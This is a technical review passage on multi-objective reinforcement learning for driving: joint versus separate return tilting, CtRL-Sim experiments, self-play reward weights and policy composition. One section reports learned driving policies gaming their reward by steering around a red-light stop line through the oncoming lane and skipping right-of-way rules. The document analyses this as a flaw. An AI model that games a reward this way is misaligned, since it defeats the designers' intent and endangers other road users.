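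If the returns are not independent given s, the two methods always draw requests from different distributions. If the distributions were the same, dividing both by exp(k₁G₁ + k₂G₂) would show that p(G₁, G₂ | s) is a constant times p(G₁ | s) × p(G₂ | s). Both p(G₁, G₂ | s) and this product sum to one, so the constant would be one and the returns would be independent.

The assumption that returns are independent is least plausible where the user most needs control. On an empty road, the distance to other cars may have little to do with progress, but at a junction where drivers either wait or rush, the safety return almost determines the progress return.

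With both coefficients at 0.3, tilting the returns separately gives a safety score of 10 in 92% of draws and a progress score of 10 in 92%. About 85% of the drawn pairs are therefore (10, 10), which no logged run achieved. Some other pairs, such as (10, 4), also match no logged run, bringing the total to 91%. Even with both coefficients at zero, 59% of pairs would match no logged run, so separate draws don't fully reproduce the logged driving when the returns are correlated.

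The program could also tilt the returns one at a time, by drawing a tilted safety return, predicting progress given that return, and then tilting the progress prediction. The table compares the requests, all with coefficients of 0.3.

| Method | Wait | Creep | Rush | No logged run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tilt | 47% | 6% | 47% | 0% |
| Separate tilts | 4% | 0.1% | 4% | 91% |
| Safety, then progress | 92% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
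| Progress, then safety | 5% | 3% | 92% | 0% |

When the program tilts the returns one at a time, it requests only pairs of scores that appear in the log, but the score it draws first takes priority even though the coefficients are equal. Once it has drawn a safety score of 10, it must draw a progress score of 0, the only one paired with 10 in the log, whatever the progress coefficient is.

With separate tilts, the car's behaviour depends on how the policy network handles an impossible target such as (10, 10). Some networks would respond by creeping and others by choosing randomly between waiting and rushing. The same two coefficients could therefore lead to creeping on about 85% of trips or on almost none.

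A third possibility is an action between the logged ones. Piché and colleagues observed this in a navigation task where the agent had to reach whichever of two goals was further left. When the goals were almost equally far left, a network that outputs a single best-fit action steered to a point between them and rarely reached either. Their joint model of actions and returns reached the correct goal half the time.

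With separate tilts, the user also cannot see the trade-off between safety and progress in the requested returns, because raising the safety coefficient leaves the distribution of requested progress unchanged. The trade-off becomes visible only when the policy fails to deliver both the safety and the progress requested.

### A Gaussian example

The junction is an extreme case because its returns take only three values. Suppose instead that safety and progress follow a joint normal distribution with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of −0.8.

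Tilting a normal distribution shifts its means but leaves its variances and covariances unchanged. By the covariance rule, each mean moves by its own coefficient plus the correlation times the other coefficient. With a correlation of −0.8 and both coefficients at 1, each mean moves by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

Tilting the two returns separately moves each mean by 1, regardless of their correlation. Tilting safety first also moves its mean to 1. Given a safety score of 1, progress has an expected value of −0.8 and a remaining variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Tilting progress with a coefficient of 1 then adds this variance to its mean, giving −0.44.

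| Method | Average safety requested | Average progress requested |
|---|---|---|
| Joint tilt | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Separate tilts | 1 | 1 |
| Safety, then progress | 1 | −0.44 |
| Progress, then safety | −0.44 | 1 |

The request (1, 1) is very ambitious, because only about one logged run in 1,300 would have a total of 2 or more. About one in four would have a total of at least 0.4, the joint tilt's average request.

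A joint tilt can also produce an average request of (1, 1), but only with coefficients of 5. Part of the difference between the methods is therefore scale, which a user could offset by lowering the separate coefficients. But that doesn't restore the relationship between the two returns. Even without a tilt, 18% of separately drawn pairs have a total more than three standard deviations from the log's average, compared with 0.3% of logged pairs.

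When the correlation is positive, separate tilts raise the means less than a joint tilt does. If the correlation were 0.8, the joint tilt would move both means to 1.8, while separate tilts would move them only to 1. Separate tilts can therefore overshoot or undershoot the effect of a joint tilt with the same settings, depending on the correlation, which may change from one state to the next.

### Predicting returns jointly

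The most direct fix is to predict the joint distribution of the returns, but this can require predicting many more numbers. The traffic simulator of Rowe and colleagues divides each of its three returns into 350 bins. Predicting the returns separately takes 1,050 numbers for each state, while predicting every combination of bins would take nearly 43 million.

A network can avoid the table by predicting the returns in sequence, with each prediction depending on the values already drawn. This represents the correlations without storing every combination. But tilting each prediction as it comes reproduces the order effect described above. To match the joint tilt, the program must choose the safety return with its consequences for progress in mind, by multiplying the probability of each safety return by

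exp(k₁G₁) × E[exp(k₂G₂) | G₁, s]

In the Gaussian example, the second factor reduces the effective safety coefficient from 1 to 0.2. The mean of safety moves to 0.2, and the tilted mean of progress becomes −0.8 × 0.2 + 0.36 = 0.2. With this factor, the order no longer matters. However, the program must predict progress for every possible safety return before it chooses one.

Another approach represents the joint distribution by a set of equally weighted example return vectors, called particles. Haußmann and Kandemir (2026) point out in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that M particles can't represent an event with a probability below 1/M. With 128 particles, an outcome that occurs in 0.5% of runs gets either no particle or a probability of at least 0.8%. Tilting can't bring back an outcome with no particle, whatever the coefficient, even if the user wants to make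 that outcome more likely.

Haußmann and Kandemir add a second model that generates new return vectors by gradually removing noise, as image generators do. They tested it on a problem with two returns and a rare catastrophe. When every method used 128 particles, the model was more accurate than the best particle method in all 60 comparisons involving rare events. When the other methods used 512 particles, which made the amount of computation similar, it was more accurate in 40 of 60.

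The noise-based generator has weaknesses that a tilt would expose. It works poorly when returns take only a few separate values, as at the junction. In a grid world where the agent could die, its estimate of the death probability was wrong by a factor of about 2.7, while the estimate from the particles was within 3%. The generator also spreads rare outcomes too widely. In one check, the fitted cluster for the catastrophe was 13 to 15 times as wide as the true one. Tilting shifts a normal cluster by the coefficient times the cluster's variance, so this error would make the shift about 170 to 225 times too large. That figure is calculated rather than measured, because Haußmann and Kandemir evaluate fixed policies and don't tilt their predictions to choose actions.

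### Two actions that differ only in correlation

One of their test problems shows why the joint distribution matters. Two actions have the same average returns on both objectives and the same spread on each. For one action, which they call concentrated, the returns have a correlation of 0.9. For the other, called hedged, the correlation is −0.9. (A third action has different averages and plays no part in the comparison here.)

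A model that predicts each return separately makes the same predictions for the concentrated action and the hedged one. But both returns are above average in 43% of runs with the concentrated action and only 7% with the hedged one, and the same percentages apply to both being below average. The right choice therefore depends on whether the user wants a good chance that both objectives succeed or protection against both failing.

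On this problem, the error in the distribution predicted by Haußmann and Kandemir's method was a fifth of the best competitor's. But when the competitors had 4,096 particles, the method's error was 2.3 times the best competitor's. A large enough set of particles can therefore represent a correlation well when no rare event is involved.

Suppose a log contains both actions equally often, and measure the returns in standard deviations. With both coefficients at 1, a joint tilt chooses the concentrated action 86% of the time. Separate tilts still choose it about 73% of the time, because the policy learned from complete return vectors and so associates a request for two high returns with that action. Conditioning the action on the whole vector therefore recovers some of the information lost by drawing the returns separately.

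But neither tilt improves the average outcome, because both actions have the same averages. The joint tilt favours the concentrated action because that action produces more runs in which both returns are high by luck. The action also produces more runs in which both are low, so the joint tilt raises the share of those runs from 25% to 38%. A user who raises both coefficients to get safer and faster driving could end up with more drives that fail on both. With both coefficients at −1, the joint tilt chooses the concentrated action just as often, but because it produces more runs in which both returns are low.

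A joint prediction is still useful here, because the program could use it to estimate how often each action meets a minimum on both objectives. But it would have to choose actions by that estimate instead of by an exponential tilt.

### Resampling candidate vectors

When a network can generate complete return vectors, the program can approximate a joint tilt without calculating every combination. It draws many vectors without a tilt, gives each a weight of exp(k₁G₁ + k₂G₂), and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. The result approaches the joint tilt as the number of vectors grows. MOGCSL, the recommendation method described earlier, already generates candidate returns, so it would need only a different selection rule.

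A stronger tilt requires more candidates. In the Gaussian example with coefficients of 1, a large set of weighted candidates is about as informative as a set two-thirds its size drawn directly from the joint tilt. With coefficients of 5, 22,000 candidates are about as informative as one direct draw, because almost all the weight falls on a few extreme vectors.

A program that has only separate predictions can draw its candidates from the separate tilts and correct them afterwards. The correct weight for each vector is

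p(G₁, G₂ | s) / ( p(G₁ | s) × p(G₂ | s) )

At the junction, (10, 10) has a joint probability of zero, so the program discards it. The weights restore the shares of Wait, Creep and Rush to 47%, 6% and 47%. However, 91% of the candidates are impossible, so a set of ten contains no possible vector 41% of the time. The program needs 52 candidates for a 99% chance of finding at least one.

These weights require some knowledge of the joint distribution, but a second network could estimate them without modelling it in full. It would learn to distinguish logged return vectors from artificial ones that combine the safety return of one run with the progress return of another from a similar state. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and assigns a vector probability c of being real, the weight is c/(1 − c). In states where the network can't distinguish the two, the returns are close to independent,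 so separate tilts are accurate enough without the weights.

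## Safety and goal-reaching in simulated driving

CtRL-Sim, the traffic simulator of Rowe and colleagues, gives every simulated driver three tilt coefficients and tilts each return separately. Its experiments therefore directly test settings chosen one objective at a time. They show that the coefficients can make drivers slightly safer or much more dangerous, but they don't measure how a coefficient for one objective affects the other two.

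### From recorded traffic to three returns

Developers often test self-driving software by replaying recorded traffic around it, but the replayed cars can't react to what the software does. Rowe and colleagues wanted simulated drivers that react, for uses such as testing self-driving truck software.

Rowe and colleagues started from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains nine-second recordings of real traffic. The recordings include positions but no actions, so for each tenth of a second a program calculates the acceleration and steering that would move each car to its next recorded position. It then carries out those actions in a simulator with a physics engine, where cars can slide and hit each other. They left out cyclists, pedestrians and every scene with traffic lights, and trained on 134,150 scenes.

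Each car has three rewards:

- **Goal:** 1 if the car ever comes within 1 metre of the place where its recording ends, and 0 otherwise.
- **Vehicle:** min(d, 15)/15 − 10c, where d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and c is 1 during a collision with a vehicle and 0 otherwise.
- **Road edge:** min(e, 5)/5 − 10b, where e is the distance in metres to the nearest road edge, and b is 1 while the car is hitting the edge and 0 otherwise.

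The network is a transformer with 8.3 million parameters. One part reads the road map and each car's starting position and goal. The other reads the states, returns and actions of up to 24 cars over the last 32 steps. For each car, it predicts the three returns-to-go, each in 350 equal bins. At every step, the program tilts these predictions and draws new targets, and the network then selects one of 1,000 combinations of acceleration and steering.

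### Raising all three coefficients

In the main test, the network controlled up to eight moving cars for eight seconds in each of 1,000 scenes. All other cars followed their recorded trajectories. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five random seeds.

| Method | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions replayed | 87.3% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| Imitation without returns | 77.4 ± 1.3% | 5.8 ± 0.2% | 12.1 ± 0.2% |
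| CtRL-Sim, no tilt | 73.0 ± 1.3% | 5.8 ± 0.4% | 11.8 ± 0.2% |
| CtRL-Sim, all coefficients at 10 | 72.9 ± 1.5% | 5.3 ± 0.2% | 11.0 ± 0.2% |
| Maximum return requested | 63.3 ± 0.8% | 5.3 ± 0.3% | 11.0 ± 0.2% |
| CtRL-Sim, recorded return as target | 77.2 ± 1.1% | 5.6 ± 0.3% | 12.2 ± 0.1% |

Tilting reduced off-road driving by 0.8 percentage points, four times the spread between seeds. It also closed most of the gap to the replayed recordings. The 0.5-point drop in collisions is less certain, because it is only slightly larger than the untilted network's spread of 0.4 points. However, when Rowe and colleagues repeated the experiment with more random actions and three seeds, collisions fell from 7.6 ± 0.3% to 6.7 ± 0.4%. Goal success barely changed in either experiment.

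Requesting the maximum return gave the same safety figures as tilting, but the share of cars that reached their goals was 9.6 percentage points lower, a difference more than six times the larger spread. The highest vehicle return requires a car to stay at least 15 metres from every other vehicle for the whole drive, which is impossible in a queue. Tilting starts from the returns that the network predicts for the current scene, so it should request lower returns there. Requesting the maximum also changed the cars' speeds more. The mismatch between the distributions of simulated and recorded speeds was 0.027, compared with 0.014 for tilting and 0.011 for no tilt, where 0 means the distributions are identical.

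Plain imitation's goal success was 4.5 points higher than the tilted network's, a difference three times the larger spread. But almost all of that loss was present before tilting. Goal success returned to 77.2% when Rowe and colleagues gave the network the return that each recorded car went on to collect, instead of drawing returns from its predictions, so the drawn returns seem to cause the loss. Drawing the returns separately may contribute, because it can produce mismatched pairs even without a tilt. But the recorded return also contains information about the future of the scene, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of separate draws.

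Greater safety didn't reduce the number of arrivals. One explanation is that the goal is where the recorded car ended up, so in most scenes at least one drive reached it without a crash. A policy can therefore usually achieve both, unlike at the junction in the earlier examples. The test also raised the goal coefficient along with the two safety coefficients, so the higher goal coefficient could have offset any arrivals lost to the higher safety coefficients.

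### Changing one coefficient at a time

A second experiment used harder cases. In each scene, the network drove one car, chosen because its goal was within 10 metres of another moving car. The other cars repeated their recorded movements and could not swerve. Rowe and colleagues varied each coefficient from −25 to 25, and collisions, off-road driving and goal success all changed fairly steadily in the intended direction.

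The paper plots each coefficient only against its own outcome. It gives the collision rate at each setting of the vehicle coefficient, but not how often those cars reached their goals or stayed on the road, which the same runs could have shown.

Some of the paper's illustrations suggest that the objectives affect each other. In one scene, a positive vehicle coefficient prevents a crash at a left turn by moving the car towards the right of its lane, which would normally bring it closer to the road edge. In another, a positive goal coefficient gets the car to its goal much faster but nearly makes it collide with a turning vehicle.

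Rowe and colleagues also relied on such an interaction to generate crashes. They lowered the goal coefficient together with one of the safety coefficients, drawing both at random between −25 and 0, because a car that doesn't have to reach its goal is freer to crash. They didn't measure how much lowering both coefficients added over lowering only one.

### Teaching the network to crash

The Waymo recordings contain mostly ordinary driving, so the network has few crashes to learn from. To add more, Rowe and colleagues used CAT, an earlier method that searches a car's plausible future paths for one that is likely to hit another car. They generated 3,577 scenes, about 60% of which contained a collision. They then trained the network for another 30 minutes on these scenes and an equal number of ordinary ones, so that it would still drive well.

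With a coefficient of −25, the fine-tuned network produced 2.1 times as many collisions and 1.8 times as many off-road violations as the original. The next table shows its results with a coefficient of −10, applied for all eight seconds or only the last four.

| Coefficient lowered | Outcome | No tilt | Whole drive | Last four seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Collided | 14.5 ± 1.5% | 28.9 ± 1.8% | 18.2 ± 2.3% |
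| Road edge | Left the road | 15.2 ± 0.9% | 21.6 ± 0.6% | 17.4 ± 1.0% |
| Goal | Reached goal | 69.0 ± 0.7% | 63.1 ± 2.6% | 64.1 ± 1.3% |

All three effects of tilting for the whole drive exceed the spreads, but they differ greatly in size. The same coefficient doubled the collision rate but lowered goal success by only 6 points. The network receives the position of the goal and learned from drivers who were heading there. A replayed car misses its goal if it ends up more than a metre from its recorded endpoint, so many of the examples with a low goal return are probably near misses. Requesting a low goal return would then mostly lead the network to imitate drives that ended near the goal.

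Tilting only in the last four seconds produced most of the full effect on arrivals but only about a quarter of the full effect on collisions. Rowe and colleagues suggest that a car can turn away from its goal late, while a crash may have to be set up earlier.

Fine-tuning also changed the effect of a given coefficient. In another test, the simulated driver encountered a planner, which was the original network with positive coefficients. When the original network also controlled the driver, it collided with the planner in 10.0% of scenes at a coefficient of −10 and 8.7% at 10. After fine-tuning, the rates were 33.8% and 18.5%. At 10, the setting for good driving, the fine-tuned network therefore crashed almost twice as often as the original did at −10, the setting for bad driving. Raising the coefficient to 50 lowered the fine-tuned network's rate to 12.8%, still above both of the original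 network's rates. A user who changes the training data therefore has to find suitable coefficients again.

CAT caused collisions in 61.4% of scenes, but its cars follow a path fixed in advance, and users can't control how aggressive they are. Rowe and colleagues also asked 24 people which method's driver behaved more like a human. Over 271 pairs of scenes, they chose CtRL-Sim 123 times and CAT 69 times, with 79 ties.

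Stronger tilts eventually produce implausible driving. At a tilt of −50, a simulated car moved erratically. Rowe and colleagues found that values between −25 and 25 generally worked better.

### Equal coefficients with unequal effects

Setting all three coefficients to 10 may not give the objectives equal influence. Over eight seconds, a car can collect up to 80 points of vehicle reward, while the goal return is at most 1 if the goal reward is given only once. The paper does not state whether the program rescales the returns before tilting them.

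Without rescaling, a coefficient of 10 would multiply the odds of a return by about 22,000 for every extra point. A car can gain a point of vehicle reward by staying 1.5 metres farther from a nearby vehicle for one second. The program would almost always request the highest return to which the network gave any real probability, and coefficients of 5 and 25 would have nearly the same effect. In the experiments, results changed steadily with the coefficient, which makes some form of rescaling more likely.

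If the program rescaled each return to run from 0 to 1, a coefficient of 10 would be as strong as the Atari setting of Lee and colleagues, which weights the highest bin 22,000 times as much as the lowest. Equal coefficients would still have unequal effects, because tilting moves a return more when that return varies more. If the goal return is always 0 or 1, a coefficient of 10 multiplies the odds of success by 22,000. If two ordinary drives have vehicle returns that differ by 0.1, it multiplies the odds of the better one over the other by only 2.7.

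Severe crashes could make this worse by widening the range of returns. A car that stays in contact with another for four seconds loses 400 points. If that were the lowest return in the log, all drives without a collision would fall in roughly the top fifth of the scale, and the tilt would barely distinguish between them. Dividing each return by its standard deviation in the current scene would make coefficients easier to compare.

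### What the safety rewards leave out

The vehicle return depends on distance from other vehicles as well as collisions, so a car that scores as safer may simply be staying farther away. A tenth of a second of contact lowers the return by 10 points, and so do two seconds of driving 7.5 metres from another vehicle instead of 15.

This can rank drives in the wrong order. Suppose one car follows another at 6 metres for eight seconds and never touches it. It collects 0.4 points per step, or 32 in total. A second car stays at least 15 metres from all others for seven seconds, then closes in steadily on one and hits it on the final step. Its return is about 64, twice that of the car that didn't crash. A positive vehicle coefficient would therefore favour requesting the second return.

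The road-edge reward has a similar flaw. On a two-lane road 7 metres wide, a car in the middle of its lane is 1.75 metres from the nearest edge and earns 0.35 points per step. A car driving along the centre line earns 0.7, although it is partly in the oncoming lane. Neither reward depends on speed, so a brief scrape receives the same penalty as an equally brief high-speed crash.

There is little sign that these flaws dominated the main experiment. Tilting affected the driving as well as the returns, reducing off-road violations and probably collisions. It also left the distribution of distances to the nearest vehicle about as close to the recorded one as before, with a mismatch of 0.018 compared with 0.020. Larger coefficients could have a different effect, and Rowe and colleagues did not report distances for the one-coefficient experiments.

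### Drivers trained with adjustable reward weights

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, control driving style with reward weights instead of tilted returns. Each simulated car gets random weights for objectives such as avoiding collisions, obeying red lights and driving smoothly, and the policy receives those weights as an input. They train the policy through self-play, in which every car runs the same policy and the policy learns by trial and error, without any recorded human driving. The cars in their simulator, Gigaflow, drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days.

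Because the policy learns from its own driving, it can find compromises that no driver in the logged data chose. The weights are meaningful only relative to the other rewards. Reaching a goal earns 1 point, and a collision subtracts α + 0.1v points, where α is the adjustable weight, from 0 to 3, and v is the speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second, a collision cancels the reward from one goal for the least cautious driver (α = 0) and from four goals for the most cautious (α = 3).

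The effect of a weight also depends on waiting time. Training discounts rewards by 0.1% for every 0.3 seconds of delay, so a three-minute wait reduces the value of a later goal from 1 to 0.55. If nothing else mattered, running the red light would give a higher return whenever the penalty was below 0.45. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to 10 seconds during training, which lowers this threshold to about 0.03. They report that the policy also learned to wait at much longer lights. They also say that lowering the red-light weight makes the policy more likely to run a light to achieve other goals, but they don't give rates.

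With the collision and off-road weights at their maximum, cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. The weights were only one reason for this, because every other car was equally cautious, the program removed random disturbances from the cars' movements, and each driver perceived its own vehicle as 10 centimetres larger on each side. The test used a single group of settings, so it doesn't show how many fewer cars reached their goals because of the extra caution.

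A separate analysis used 200 random combinations of 12 settings to find which settings best explained differences in the cars' paths. The preferred position within the lane had the greatest influence, followed by how close the car had to come to its goal. The collision weight was not among the top six. This may be because collisions are rare in these scenes at any weight, so changing their frequency would hardly affect the typical path.

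The policy also did well on Waymo recordings in another simulator, Waymax. It collided in 0.43% of scenes and drove 7% farther in total than the recorded cars, so it did not avoid collisions by standing still. In Waymax, recorded driving left the road in only 0.32% of scenes, compared with 10.7% of cars in the replays of Rowe and colleagues. The two tests use different simulators and select different cars, but a gap this large suggests that tilting can't remove many of CtRL-Sim's off-road events, because they come from the replay or the way it detects road edges.

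### How much difference the weights make

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and measured how the weights affected safety. Their collision and off-road weights range from 0 to 1. Cars with very low off-road weights hit the road border more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no visible difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that a car gains little by hitting the border, so even a small penalty is enough to prevent it.

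Collisions depended on both drivers' collision weights. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. If one driver had a low weight, the other driver's weight made little difference. Setting one car to drive cautiously may therefore do little to protect it from careless drivers. The 49% figure may be somewhat inflated, because a collision ended a car's run only if its weight was at least 0.5, so careless cars could crash again.

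Sisask and colleagues did not report how often cars with different weights reached their waypoints, so this experiment also doesn't show how much caution reduces a car's chance of arriving. In their tests on CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, cars sometimes avoided a crash but still failed to arrive. This happened when a car controlled by their policy overtook another vehicle and met an oncoming car. The policy's car and the oncoming car both braked in time but then stayed there, blocking each other.

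### Following the reward instead of the rule

For the CARLA tests, Sisask and colleagues set the penalties, including the one for crossing a red light, to the maximum used in training. They then inspected 110 red-light violations. About 84% seemed to arise because CARLA and the training simulator define a violation differently. In the other 16%, the car drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane. This avoids the penalty because the line covers only the lane entering the junction. Raising the red-light weight would encourage this manoeuvre, because it increases the penalty for crossing the line but not for driving on the wrong side of the road.

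The policy also avoided collisions without following right-of-way rules. In 63 constructed scenes, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approached on a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of scenes. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scene. Training did not reward yielding at these lines, and both cars used the same policy, so they could avoid each other through a shared convention that differed from the right-of-way rules.

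Human drivers may not share that convention. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Its method adds a reward for driving that a model of recorded traffic scores as human-like. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested policies among copies of themselves and among cars that follow a standard rule-based driving model. At-fault collisions differed between the two kinds of traffic, and the gap was wider when the reward included comfort and lane-keeping as well as goals and safety. The paper credits Gigaflow's random weights with producing more robust drivers, but notes that developers must search for a good range of weights instead of a good reward.

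## Combining policies trained for different objectives

The methods so far use one network for all objectives. Another approach trains a separate policy for each objective and lets the user mix them afterwards. A developer could then add an objective such as comfort by training one more policy, without retraining the policies for safety and progress. The mixture is exact when it multiplies the probabilities of complete runs. Most programs mix the policies one step at a time, but this can lead the car away from a good compromise.

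### Multiplying policies adds their rewards

Suppose the safety policy and the progress policy both start from the same reference distribution p(run), such as logged driving. Each maximises the average return on its own objective minus the divergence penalty β described earlier, so each is an exponential tilt with k = 1/β:

pᵢ(run) = p(run) × exp(kGᵢ) / Zᵢ

Here Gᵢ is the run's return on objective i, and Zᵢ makes the probabilities sum to one. To mix the two policies, the program raises each run's probability to the power of the preference weight and multiplies the results:

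p₁(run)^w × p₂(run)^(1−w) = p(run) × exp(k(wG₁ + (1 − w)G₂)) / (Z₁^w × Z₂^(1−w))

The denominator is the same for every run, so it cancels when the program rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The result is the reference distribution tilted by the weighted sum of the returns. Training a single policy on that weighted sum, with the same penalty, would give the same distribution. This holds for any number of objectives whose weights sum to one.

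At the junction with k = 0.3, the safety policy waits in 92% of runs, creeps in 3% and rushes in 5%. The progress policy waits in 5%, creeps in 3% and rushes in 92%. Multiplying the two policies with equal weights gives 46% Wait, 8% Creep and 46% Rush, the same as a joint tilt with both coefficients at 0.15. Separate tilts inside one policy can condition on impossible pairs of returns. The product avoids this because each policy assigns probabilities to complete runs. Like the joint tilt, however, the product keeps Creep below its 10% share of the logged runs.

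Multiplying also differs from picking one of the two policies at random before each drive, which would produce creeping only 3% of the time, as rarely as either policy does alone.

### What the identity requires

Both policies need the same penalty β. If β is 1 for safety and 10 for progress, equal weights produce coefficients of 0.5 and 0.05, so safety counts ten times as much as progress when the user intended them to count equally. A developer who knows both penalties can correct the weights. If the corrected weights don't sum to one, the program must also multiply by the reference policy, raised to the power that brings the total to one.

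The policies must also share the same reference. If they were trained on different logs, their product tilts a blend of the two logs, and any run missing from either log gets probability zero.

Accuracy is harder to guarantee, because the best compromise may be a run that neither policy often produces. At k = 1, the safety policy and the progress policy each creep in about one run in 1,800, but their product should creep in 3.9% of runs. If the networks overestimated each policy's probability of creeping by a factor of ten, the product would creep in 29% of runs. Testing each policy alone would hardly reveal the error, since both would still creep in fewer than 1% of runs.

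Chance causes a different problem, as it does for any tilt. In the busy road example, tilting complete runs would remove collisions from the Go runs. The algebra still holds, but no policy can produce the resulting distribution.

### Why mixing at every step can fail

There are too many possible runs to multiply the policies' probabilities for every one, so programs usually multiply their probabilities for each action available in the current state. This gives wrong results when the objectives require different actions later.

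Suppose a car chooses between two options. Option X leads to a second choice between returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10). Option Y leads directly to (8, 8). With equal weights, any run through X scores 5 and Y scores 8, so the car should choose Y.

The safety and progress policies both value X at 10, the first because it would later choose (10, 0) and the second because it would later choose (0, 10). Each estimate is correct for the policy that made it, but the car can make only one of those later choices. Averaging the estimates gives 10 for X and 8 for Y, so the mixture picks X and ends up with an average of 5 across the two objectives.

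Policies that randomise have the same problem. Suppose the reference picks each option with equal probability and k = 1. Multiplying the probabilities of complete runs selects Y 95% of the time. If the probabilities are instead multiplied step by step, X is selected 79% of the time and the average score falls from 7.9 to 5.6.

The step-by-step product leaves out how much the two policies will agree later. For any state, their overlap is

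Σₐ p₁(a | s)^w × p₂(a | s)^(1−w)

The overlap between the policies equals 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 when they choose different actions. At the second choice after X, the overlap is 0.0135. After Y, no choices remain, so the overlap is 1. Multiplying the odds of X by 0.0135 lowers its probability from 79% to 5%, which matches the product over complete runs.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, trace the error to maximizing each objective's return separately before adding the results. This total is at least as high as the highest summed return that a single policy can achieve, and it is higher whenever no single policy is best for every objective.

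The error can stop an agent from moving. In one example, the agent can go to either of two goals or stay where it is, and the run ends when it reaches a goal. If each goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, going to a goal scores 1. Staying scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because each objective's estimate assumes that the agent will go to that objective's goal next. The scores are the same at every step, so the agent stays forever. Adding randomness doesn't fix this, because the values themselves are wrong.

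In a maze game modelled on Pac-Man, agents that combined such estimates got stuck when the discount factor was high. They scored high when it was low, but their performance became very unstable when Laroche and colleagues added noise.

### Bounding and correcting the overestimate

Step-by-step mixing can still work well if the policies rarely conflict. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) average the Q-functions of separately trained policies, which estimate the return that will follow each action. The policies also earn a bonus for randomness. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues prove that the divergence between two such policies limits how far their mixture falls short of the best policy for the combined reward. The loss is small if the policies agree or if the actions one favors make little difference to the other's return.

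With this method, a real robot arm stacked Lego blocks while avoiding a Lego tower. This is probably a favourable case, because many movements avoid the tower equally well and the stacking policy is free to choose among them. The method could cover all 1,023 possible combinations of ten objectives with only ten policies.

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, turn the overlap into an exact correction. For two policies and a deterministic step from state s to state s′, the amount to subtract from the averaged Q-values is

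C(s, a) = −(γ/k) × log Σ p₁(a′ | s′)^w × p₂(a′ | s′)^(1−w) × exp(−k × C(s′, a′))

where the sum runs over the next actions a′ and γ is the discount factor. The last factor carries forward any disagreement that comes later still. In the example above, with k = 1 and no discounting, each policy values X at 9.31, which is 10 minus the penalty for departing from the reference at the second choice. The correction is 4.31, which leaves 5.00 for X against 8 for Y.

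The correction depends on the preference weights, so a network has to learn it for the whole range of weights. Hunt and colleagues note that learning it becomes much harder with more than two objectives. They report that their method matched or outperformed the alternatives on every task they tried.

One of those alternatives, generalised policy improvement, can instead underestimate an action's value. It calculates how well each existing policy would do under the user's weights and picks the action with the highest value under any of them. In the example, both policies would score 5 after X, so the program correctly picks Y. If the second choice also included (9, 9), neither policy would take it, so the program would still value X at 5 and pick Y, which scores 8. A program using the averaged Q-functions would pick X because it overestimates its value at 10, then take (9, 9) and score 9.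 Hunt and colleagues describe the two methods' failures as complementary.

### Critics that evaluate one shared policy

The overestimate disappears if each objective's estimate is based on how the car will actually behave. Russell and Zimdars proposed this method, called Q-decomposition, in 2003. Each objective has its own Q-function, and a central program picks the action with the highest total Q-value. As *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, the Q-functions learn from the actions the central program selects. This prevents an "illusion of control", in which each objective's estimate assumes that this objective alone will determine what happens next.

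For a fixed policy π, the sum is exact:

w × Q₁(s, a) + (1 − w) × Q₂(s, a) = Q(s, a)

Here Q₁ and Q₂ are the expected returns on the two objectives under π, and Q is the expected weighted return under the same policy. The equation holds because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when outcomes depend on chance. For example, if the central program splits the second choice evenly, X has a value of 5 under both Q-functions and the car picks Y.

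The drawback is that the Q-functions now depend on the weights used in training. With a weight of 0.9 on safety, the best plan is to take X and then (10, 0), which scores 9. But the Q-functions learned under equal weights still give X the values (5, 5), so a user who changed the weight to 0.9 without retraining would get Y and a score of 8. The separately trained policies would choose correctly at this weight. In this example, they choose wrongly only when the weight on safety is between 0.2 and 0.8, the range a user who wants a compromise would use.

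Laroche and colleagues tested the same remedy in their maze, training each objective's estimate on the combined policy. The agent scored well and tolerated noise, although their guarantee holds only if every estimate uses the full state. They also tried estimates that assume random future actions. These can be learned without knowing the combined policy, but they made the agent too cautious to collect fruit near the ghosts, since a random player would often run into them.

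*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* points out that even in an exact weighted sum of objectives, a low-priority objective can override a high-priority one if its rewards are large enough. Its method transforms the objectives before adding them so that the sum respects a strict order of priority.

### VaDar's test with a task and an obstacle

A critic is a network that learns a Q-function. Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *VADAR* that, with fixed weights and perfect critics, training one critic per objective gives the same policy as adding the rewards first and training a single critic. However, they find that the two approaches behave differently in practice.

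VaDar trains one policy with several critics. Saxena and colleagues designed it mainly for long robot tasks, with one critic for each intermediate goal, but they also tested it on two competing objectives. In this test, a simulated disc pushes a T-shaped block into a target position near a round obstacle. The task reward is 5 on each step when the block covers at least 95% of the target and −1 otherwise. The safety reward falls from 0 to −5 as the disc or the block approaches the obstacle. A run succeeds if the block reaches the target and nothing touches the obstacle.

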